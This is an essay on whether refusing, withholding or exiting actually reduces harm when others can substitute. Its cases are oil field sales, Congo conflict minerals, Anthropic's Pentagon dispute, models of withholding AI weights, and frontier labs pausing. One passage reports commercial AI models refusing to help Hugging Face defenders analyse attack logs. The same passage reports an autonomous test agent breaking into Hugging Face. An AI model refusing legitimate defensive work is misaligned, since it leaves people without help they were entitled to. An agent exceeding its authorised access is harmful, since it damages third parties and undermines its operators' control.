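When an oil company sells a field, its emissions targets normally stop applying there. Campaigners want the sale contract to pass those targets on to the buyer. In *Climate Principles for Oil and Gas Mergers and Acquisitions* (2023), the Environmental Defense Fund and Ceres, a US group that works with investors on climate risk, ask buyers and sellers to maintain climate standards and disclosure after a deal.

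An enforceable sale contract could require the buyer to accept a limit on flaring and methane, publish measurements every year and let an independent auditor inspect the field. The buyer would also have to impose the same terms on anyone who bought the field later.

The buyer's promise can be hard to enforce because, in many legal systems, a court compensates the seller only for its own loss. If the buyer flares more gas, the seller loses little or nothing, so it may recover almost no money. It is better to hold back part of the sale price until the buyer has met its targets. As with deposits on old ships, the amount has to exceed what the buyer would save by breaking its promise.

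The seller also needs a reason to enforce the clause. It may prefer not to publicise a breach at a field it used to own, especially if it would have to return to court in another country. The contract could let the auditor decide whether the buyer has met the target, and require any forfeited money to go to a local environmental fund.

Limits need careful wording because emissions per barrel often rise as a field gets older. Suppose a field's pumps and compressors emit 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year however much oil it produces. At a million barrels a year, that is 10 kilograms a barrel. If production halves, the figure doubles to 20 kilograms even if the buyer runs the field the same way. A limit on total emissions avoids this problem and also constrains a buyer that increases output without capturing more gas.

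Few companies, if any, seem to have adopted such clauses in full. No large oil company appears to have published a sale contract that binds the buyer to the seller's emissions targets. Most of these contracts are confidential, so some may contain similar terms, but the public cannot check whether buyers comply with them.

Price is an obstacle. A buyer that has to install new equipment will offer less, and a seller that insists on the equipment may lose the buyer to a competitor selling another field. A government could solve this by requiring the same conditions before approving any sale.

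### When many buyers leave at once: Congo's minerals

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo have long made money from tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2010, requires companies listed in the United States to report whether they use these minerals from Congo or its neighbours, and how they checked the source. Companies may still buy Congolese minerals, but many buyers decided that avoiding the region was easier than investigating every mine.

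Congo's president suspended small-scale mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. When the ban ended, major buyers were refusing minerals that nobody could certify as conflict-free, and legal exports collapsed.

In *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017), Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim used records of conflict events from before and after the policies to compare changes in violence between parts of eastern Congo with many tin, tungsten and tantalum mines and parts with fewer. They found that looting of civilians increased and that battles shifted towards gold-mining areas. Gold is valuable in small amounts and easy to smuggle, so the new rules did much less to restrict it.

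Parker and Vadheim's explanation draws on the economist Mancur Olson's idea of *stationary bandits*. An armed group that controls a mine can tax it every week, so it has some reason to let miners work and keep rival groups away. If the mine stops making money, the group may leave and rob villages instead.

Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt extended the analysis to 2015 in *More legislation, more violence?* (2018). They estimated that, in an area with an average number of tin, tungsten and tantalum mines, the Dodd-Frank Act increased the incidence of battles by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28% from their pre-law averages. The increase therefore seems to have been more than a short-term effect of the mineral trade adjusting to the law.

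These are relative increases, so the absolute change depends on how common the violence was before. If an area had looting in four of every hundred months, a 51% rise would bring that to about six.

Lost income may have done further harm. In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea (2016) estimated that the probability of an infant dying rose by 143% in villages near the mines that the policy targeted. They also found signs that mothers there were using less health care for their babies.

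Researchers dispute what caused the violence, because other events could explain part of it. In 2011, the Congolese army withdrew units from parts of the east to reorganise them, which gave armed groups room to expand. In 2012, a group called M23 began a major rebellion. The comparison between areas does not fully remove these effects, because the army and the rebels were not spread evenly across the region. The conflict data also rely heavily on news reports, which may miss more violence in remote places.

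The effects of the US law are also hard to separate from those of Congo's own mining ban, which came only two months later. The longer study helps because it found that violence stayed higher for years after the ban ended, but it cannot rule out every other influence.

The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2024 that the disclosure rule had not reduced violence in eastern Congo and was associated with a spread of violence, particularly around small gold mines. Supporters of the law point out that armed groups have left many tin, tungsten and tantalum mines. Both can be true, since the groups may have moved to gold mines or started looting.

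The leakage formula would not have predicted most of this harm. It predicts low leakage when many buyers leave together. The legal trade in Congo did shrink sharply, but the miners lost their income and the armed groups found other ways to make money. Anyone assessing a joint exit therefore has to consider what everyone who depended on the trade will do next.

Some companies found an alternative to leaving. In 2011 Motorola Solutions and the component maker AVX started Solutions for Hope, which bought tantalum from selected Congolese mines and tracked it through a closed supply chain. Projects like this kept some miners in work, but they began with only a few mines, and most buyers had already left the region.

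## Refusing a customer or withholding a model in AI

Unlike an oil company that sells a well, an AI developer that turns away a customer keeps its model and can sell it to others or change its mind later. Other people can also gain the same capability without taking anything from the developer.

When a developer refuses a customer or withholds a model, similar capabilities may still be available elsewhere. A rival may train a comparable model independently or through *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers. A trained model is also a set of numbers, called *weights*, that anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run. Thieves may copy the weights, or a developer may publish an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

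A leakage rate measured on a single date is a poor guide to the effect of a refusal. If a refusal stops a customer for a month and a rival then supplies the same thing, leakage goes from zero to 100%. It is more useful to estimate how long each group of users would take to get an adequate substitute, and what that delay would prevent.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

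That autumn the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. It also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so limiting Claude to lawful uses would not be enough.

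On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Here the customer was making the "someone else will do it anyway" argument. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

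Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Replacing a system takes longer than signing a contract, though. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which suggests that the department could not switch at once. By 1 May the department had agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. They were SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon's AI chief said that avoiding dependence on one supplier was a priority, Tom's Hardware reported. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon will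 find it even easier to replace one that refuses something in future.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and that the designation did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. It also found that Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a Claude model once the military had installed it.

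On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court's record made a rehearing likely. For now, Anthropic remains blacklisted under the law at issue in this case, despite its win in the other court.

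The practical effect is narrower than Hegseth first announced. He had told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. In court, government lawyers said that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Contractors could even use it to write software for a national security system, under a general licence. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April. Even so, Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that the refusal could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

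### Whether the new suppliers were less careful

OpenAI claims in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. The table compares the main terms. Google's contract is classified, so the Google column relies on press reports, mainly Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

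| | Anthropic's earlier terms | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance | Should not happen without human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | Should not happen without human oversight |
| Technical safeguards | Anthropic could not see or block particular uses | OpenAI runs its own filters, in the cloud only | Google adjusts its filters at the government's request |

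OpenAI has a reasonable case on technical safeguards. Anthropic had only written limits and could not directly see what the military did with Claude. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its filters and that its own security-cleared staff will be involved. If this works as described, OpenAI could notice a breach that Anthropic would have missed.

Anthropic's wording was stricter, however. OpenAI's weapons clause applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it prohibits nothing that the department's policy allows. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to current laws and policies, but the published clause dates only one of them, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract rules out. This argument is weaker for a weapon with a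 reliable data link, which might be able to use a model in the cloud.

After criticism, OpenAI and the department changed the surveillance terms within days. On 2 March they added a sentence that prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, and agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract. Critics quoted in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) think the word "intentionally" leaves a large loophole. US agencies have long collected Americans' data while spying on foreigners, and have argued that this is legal because the Americans were not the target.

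Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract. Many of the people involved also have a stake in the answer. OpenAI had just won the contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo, runs a competitor. One of The Intercept's critics, Brad Carson, co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Another, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

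Google's terms look weaker than OpenAI's. Google changes its filters on request and reportedly has no veto over how the government uses its models. In July, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) raised concerns about misuse under the eight agreements and about how little Congress and the public know about the military's use of these tools.

Anthropic's refusal did not necessarily increase harm, even if every new supplier is less careful than Anthropic was. By late February the department was no longer offering the old terms. If Anthropic had stayed, it would probably have had to accept "all lawful uses", much as its competitors did. The refusal should therefore be judged by comparing the other companies' models, under their own terms, with Claude without the two limits. By that measure, it may have changed little about what the military can do. It may have done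 some good if public attention to the dispute helped bring about OpenAI's extra surveillance clause.

A compromise might have changed this. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, the department's negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". If a deal with slightly weaker limits was available, refusing may have meant giving up more than it appears.

### Google leaves a military project and comes back

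In 2018 Google gave up its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work.

Google's refusal did not last either. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, although more than 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal. Fortune (2026) observes that Google can now argue, as it could not in 2018, that several competitors have accepted similar terms. Google had kept its technology and engineers, so it only had to sign a contract to resume this work, whereas a company that had sold an oil field would have to buy it back.

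Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review.

### Who waits when a developer withholds a model

The Pentagon is a single customer with many suppliers, but withholding a powerful model from the public affects many groups at once, and some can find a substitute much sooner than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for *dual-use* systems, which can help both attackers and defenders. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help criminals break in and companies fix the flaws first.

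When a firm withholds a model, a state agency or an organised criminal group may still be able to steal the weights, distil the model or buy access through intermediaries, options that a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually doesn't have. Withholding may therefore delay defenders for longer than the attackers it is meant to stop.

Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of getting an adequate substitute at any moment, given by a yearly rate λ. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the share of the group still without a substitute after t years is e^(−λt). In the main example, λ is 0.95 for capable adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. These values are illustrative assumptions, as nobody has measured the real rates.

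| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Without a substitute after one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 25% |

Publishing the model today would therefore give 39 of every 100 capable adversaries, and 50 of every 100 defenders, something they would otherwise lack in a year. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds more to defence than to sophisticated attack. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, the shares are 82% and 22%.

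A group's overall rate is the sum of the rates for each of its routes. Suppose adversaries' rate of 0.95 a year consists of 0.30 from theft, 0.25 from distillation and 0.40 from other developers' models. Preventing theft would cut their rate to 0.65 and lengthen their average wait to about 1.5 years, without delaying any defender. A developer that withholds a model but protects its weights badly delays defenders while leaving adversaries able to steal it.

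The model also gives something close to a leakage rate. Commey discounts the future at 35% a year, so harm next year counts for less than harm now. At that rate, capable adversaries get λ/(λ + 0.35), or 73%, of the access immediate release would have given them, and withholding prevents the other 27%. At a discount rate of 5%, leakage would be 95%, because most of the period that counts comes after the adversaries have found a substitute. Withholding is therefore most valuable when a short delay matters a lot, for instance while companies repair a dangerous flaw.

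### Why faster adversaries do not settle the case for release

The comparison so far leaves out casual attackers, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not steal one or train their own. Withholding the model may keep nearly all of them from getting the capability.

Suppose the three groups are the same size, and that one defender prevents as much harm as one capable adversary causes. Release then has an advantage of about 11 points after a year (50 minus 39). It loses that advantage if each casual attacker does more than 11% as much harm as a capable adversary.

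Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. If someone later finds a far more dangerous use for the model, people will still have their copies. Commey counts this permanence as a separate drawback, and if it is large enough, release is the wrong choice however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

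Developers also have options between full secrecy and full release. They can publish open weights with default safeguards, such as refusing to write malicious code. Skilled attackers can remove these safeguards, but Commey's main example assumes that the safeguards still prevent 62% of casual misuse while making defensive work 13% less effective. A developer can also give selected defenders access before publishing the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic began a similar programme, Project Glasswing, to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, though the programme did not commit Anthropic to publishing the weights.

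A head start protects people only if defenders finish their repairs before adversaries get a substitute. If defenders take about five months on average, as in Commey's main example, a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months to get a substitute, the same head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and lengthening it hardly helps.

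Under Commey's main assumptions, the best policy is a head start of about 1.7 years, followed by release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum in the analysis. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44%, a head start in 31%, keeping the AI model under the developer's control in 18%, and release with minimal safeguards in 7%.

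These percentages are not probabilities. Keeping control won in only 8% of cases when Commey narrowed the range of assumptions, and in 32% when the range was wider. The model is more useful for showing which facts matter than for choosing a policy.

Restrictions on AI models sometimes hinder real defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later traced the intrusion to its own internal tests. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that defenders may need a substitute within hours.

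### How far behind open-weight models are

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has the best available measure of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026 it reported that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in its tests from January to September 2025. The lag may differ for other skills, and the evidence on longer cyber tasks comes from only a few tests.

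If capable adversaries waited 5.5 months on average (the middle of the newer range), about 11% would still lack a substitute after a year, rather than 39%. However, the institute measured the lag from the day a closed model went on sale. A model that a company keeps internal may take longer to match, because outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot use.

A published model can also be hard to run. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A state agency can afford those more easily than a small hospital. But some open-weight models are cheap to use. The institute estimated that, at advertised prices, a long cyber test cost about $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus.

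Two assumptions in Commey's model also hold less well when developers release open-weight models. The first is that each group searches for a substitute independently, but one release can supply adversaries and defenders on the same day. The second is that casual attackers find substitutes at a rate near zero, which is realistic only until somebody publishes an adequate model that is cheap to use. After that, one developer's decision to withhold its own model no longer does much to stop them.

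Some US businesses already use these alternatives. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company relied a lot on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and called it fast and cheap. His example shows that a large company can build part of its service on an open-weight model. But Airbnb chose Qwen for speed and cost, so the example doesn't show what a customer would do after a refusal.

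Some members of Congress have proposed barring Chinese models from government use. A ban might reduce one security risk, but it would mainly restrict defenders, since attackers would ignore it. In Commey's terms, it would lower the defenders' rate, unless American open models filled the gap, and leave the adversaries' rate unchanged. Commey notes that the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models.

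### What a developer should estimate first

Before refusing a customer, a developer should find out which other firms could supply it and how long they would take to get a working system in place. It should compare the terms those firms would likely accept with the terms it would have to accept to keep the customer, which may be worse than those in its current contract. It also needs to know what the customer already has. Anthropic could not switch off the copies of Claude that the military had installed, much as drug makers could not recover the execution drugs that states had stockpiled. The developer should also plan for retaliation, including several months of it before a court rules.

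Refusing specific uses is often easier to defend than refusing a customer entirely. Anthropic objected to two uses and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the military could not easily say that the company had put military operations at risk. Limits are also easier to agree on before a customer depends on the product.

Before withholding a model, a developer should list the routes by which capable adversaries, casual attackers and defenders could get a substitute good enough for the task in question, and estimate how long each group would take. The developer should judge substitutes on that task rather than by a general benchmark score, because a model can match a rival at finding software flaws and still be much worse at breaking into a network. A range of estimates can show where more research would help most. For example, if capable adversaries would wait somewhere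 between four months and two years on average, between 5% and 61% of them would still lack the capability after a year. A developer with a range that wide should narrow it before claiming that withholding the model would delay them for long.

To assess the benefit to defenders, the developer should estimate how many repairs they would complete and how soon, rather than how many of them would have access. It should also record how often its safeguards block legitimate work and how long it takes to approve an exception. Hospitals and emergency responders may need an approved model installed on their own computers before an attack.

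A developer's own interests can distort these estimates, so they need an outside check too. Keeping a model closed protects the developer's subscription income, while publishing the weights can undercut a competitor and leave other people to suffer the harm from misuse. Commey suggests that the developer also state in advance which events would make it reconsider the decision, such as a comparable foreign release, a sharp fall in running costs, or defenders failing to deploy the repairs they had promised.

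## Pausing or leaving frontier AI development

Pausing goes further than withholding a model because it also stops work on the next one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

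The replacement argument can also be made about a *frontier developer*, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. This case differs from oil and coal because the main concern is who builds the most powerful systems first, and how soon.

### What Anthropic promised and what it dropped

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as helping people to make biological weapons. If those safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI.

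The promise always had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version was broader, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for not correcting them.

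Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new policy: tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and some of the strongest safeguards, such as security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers, were more than any single company could achieve alone. The old rule also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

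Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do. Many of the stronger safeguards have become recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. If it decides to go ahead largely because other developers' models pose the risk anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must approve the report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe its efforts to encourage regulation.

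Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of a large, top-tier research team:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

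Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the case Anthropic's argument is about. In the same policy, Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The claim about the weakest developers was therefore a forecast, and Anthropic had no example of a careful developer that had paused and lost the lead to a careless one.

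OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written similar exceptions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets it relax its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that its adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them. One careless developer could therefore give all three companies a reason to weaken or forgo safeguards.

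### What the claim depends on

If the leading developer stops, frontier progress is delayed by the time the runner-up needs to reach the point where the leader would have been. If a developer in second or third place stops, the direct delay may be close to zero. Leads also seem to be short. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The delay may be even shorter if the departing developer's researchers, chips and customers go to its competitors. But the remaining developers would be under less pressure to hurry, which could lengthen the delay.

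When a frontier developer leaves, the remaining developer with the weakest protections can set the pace only if it is also one of the fastest. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). A failing safety grade doesn't show that a company is close to taking the lead. If Anthropic left, the most likely leader would probably be its main competitor, OpenAI, which ranked first in the index's risk assessment category.

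**How much more careful the leaver is.** Anthropic may well be more careful than OpenAI, but recent incidents make it hard to say by how much. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that both cared more about beating each other and their foreign rivals than about safety.

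Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, as they can from today's models. A company that closed would lose access to such models, while one that paused would keep the models it has and could move staff from making them more capable to making them safer.

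Anthropic's influence is easier to document than its safety advantage. Its policy helped shape laws in California and New York as well as the EU's code of practice for AI developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies usually then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". But influence by example can also lower standards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

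### What six months would have to be worth

Suppose that if a careful developer exits, the most advanced systems arrive six months later, but the chance that a careless developer leads rises from 30% to 45%. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if a careful developer leads and 10% if a careless one does. These numbers are invented for illustration.

If the developer stays, the overall risk is 0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 10% = 6.5%. If it leaves, the risk before counting any benefit from the delay is 0.55 × 5% + 0.45 × 10% = 7.25%. Leaving therefore reduces the overall risk only if the extra six months cut the 7.25% by more than a tenth, to below 6.5%.

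The result depends on how much more dangerous a careless leader is.

| Risk under a careless leader, relative to a careful one | Cut in risk that the six months must achieve |
| --- | --- |
| The same | Any cut at all |
| 2 times | 10% |
| 3 times | 16% |
| 5 times | 21% |
| 10 times | 27% |

The exit makes the careless developer only one and a half times as likely to lead, so the required cut in risk never exceeds 33%, however dangerous that developer is. Someone who believes six months would cut the risk by more than a third should therefore favour the exit. Someone who thinks the other developers would waste the time should oppose it, unless they expect a careless leader to be no more dangerous than a careful one.

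Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. If 18 months would halve the risk, and each month cut the remaining risk by the same proportion, six months would cut it by about 21%. The exit would then be worthwhile as long as a careless leader were no more than about 4.6 times as dangerous. But Amodei had in mind a coordinated slowdown in which developers use the time to make their models safer, and when only one company leaves, the others have not promised to do that.

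Losing safety research makes the exit harder to justify. If that loss raised the risk under every possible leader by a twentieth, the required cut in the main example would rise from 10% to about 15%.

An exit could also lead to government action. Suppose it bought no time by itself but might prompt a joint slowdown that halved the original risk, from 6.5% to 3.25%. The chance of a slowdown would need to be above 19% for the exit to reduce risk overall. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that 63% of Americans told the pollster Pew in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, so the public may be receptive. But if most people are already worried, an exit may add little as a further warning.

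The example counts only the risk of catastrophe. It leaves out the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, that a delay would postpone.

### The case against staying

Any developer can make Anthropic's argument. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should continue. They cannot all be right. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause, but no developer paused.

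Critics also say that staying makes the race faster and brings more money into it. In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of warning about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, while weakening its safety promises and lobbying for rules that served its own interests. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined the signatories.

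The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, one of the researchers who compared selling shares with voting. Some others, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, work at AI companies and have commercial interests. The statement does not ask Anthropic to stop developing AI. Someone could agree that Anthropic is unsafe and still think its exit would leave a worse company in the lead.

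Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, though he writes that it also has more influence over its competitors. He argues that Anthropic's record supports its strategy overall, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That is his own assessment, and nobody has measured how much Anthropic's presence speeds up its competitors. If the effect is large, Anthropic's exit would delay frontier AI development by more than its technical lead alone suggests.

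Competition can also make a careful company less careful. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker promises speed up development, and faster development encourages companies to weaken their promises further. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers add that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI and have gradually reversed those bans. If a careful developer becomes more like its competitors each year, the case for keeping it in the race weakens. In the example, any useful delay justifies leaving once a careless leader is no more dangerous than a careful one.

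Williams and Freund were initially negative about Anthropic's policy change but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they value the new risk reports. However, they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have attracted more attention than a report in which the company calls the risk too high and carries on. They also think Anthropic's own reasoning should have led it to push harder for regulation.

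Abiri argues that when governments give up safety rules to get ahead in AI, the lead disappears within months, while the danger from weaker rules remains. If that is right, being first also gives a careful company little lasting protection. But it would weaken the case for leaving too, because competitors that catch up within months would soon make up for the company's absence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and that cooperation would serve every country better than racing. These arguments support binding everyone to the same rules more than they support one company stopping alone.

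In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which calls for companies to stop even if others continue. He considers it an obvious moral principle that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent it, whatever others do. Amodei would reply that Anthropic is not on that track. He believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He does not say what evidence would change his mind, which makes the promise hard to check.

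### A model in which competitors slow down too

Anthropic assumes that competitors would continue if it paused. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows how the reverse could happen. In its model, firms compete to be first to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe.

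According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, the model starts from two assumptions. Firms see enormous value in being first, and any one of them could cause a catastrophe that would harm them all.

If one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. This is probably because a firm with a slower competitor does not have to sacrifice as much safety to keep up. If one firm gives up 10 units of speed and the others respond by giving up 2, the total falls by 12 and the leakage rate is −20%. By contrast, when a coal mine closes, its competitors produce more.

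Several conditions have to hold before the result applies to a real company.

- **Competitors must believe the commitment.** A company that has already withdrawn one promise to pause will find this harder. Outside inspectors could help.
- **They must take the risk of catastrophe seriously.** A company that thinks the risk is close to zero has no safety reason to slow down.
- **They must not gain much from the leaver's losses.** The model treats each firm's resources as given. In practice, customers may leave a paused company for its competitors, which could then spend more on speed.
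- **The firm has to slow down rather than disappear.** The commitment result concerns a cautious firm that is still in the race, so it does not show what would happen if the most careful firm closed.

The model also helps explain why companies race towards something they consider dangerous. Splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to put more into speed and less into safety. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because each would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources speeds up AGI and makes it safer when there are fewer firms than this, but increases the risk when there are more. Restricting computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a race among many firms and increase it in a race among few.

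Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give a self-interested reason for a company to call for regulation. A rule that slows every company lets each one spend more on safety without falling behind. Critics who call such lobbying self-serving may therefore be partly right, even if the rule would help everyone.

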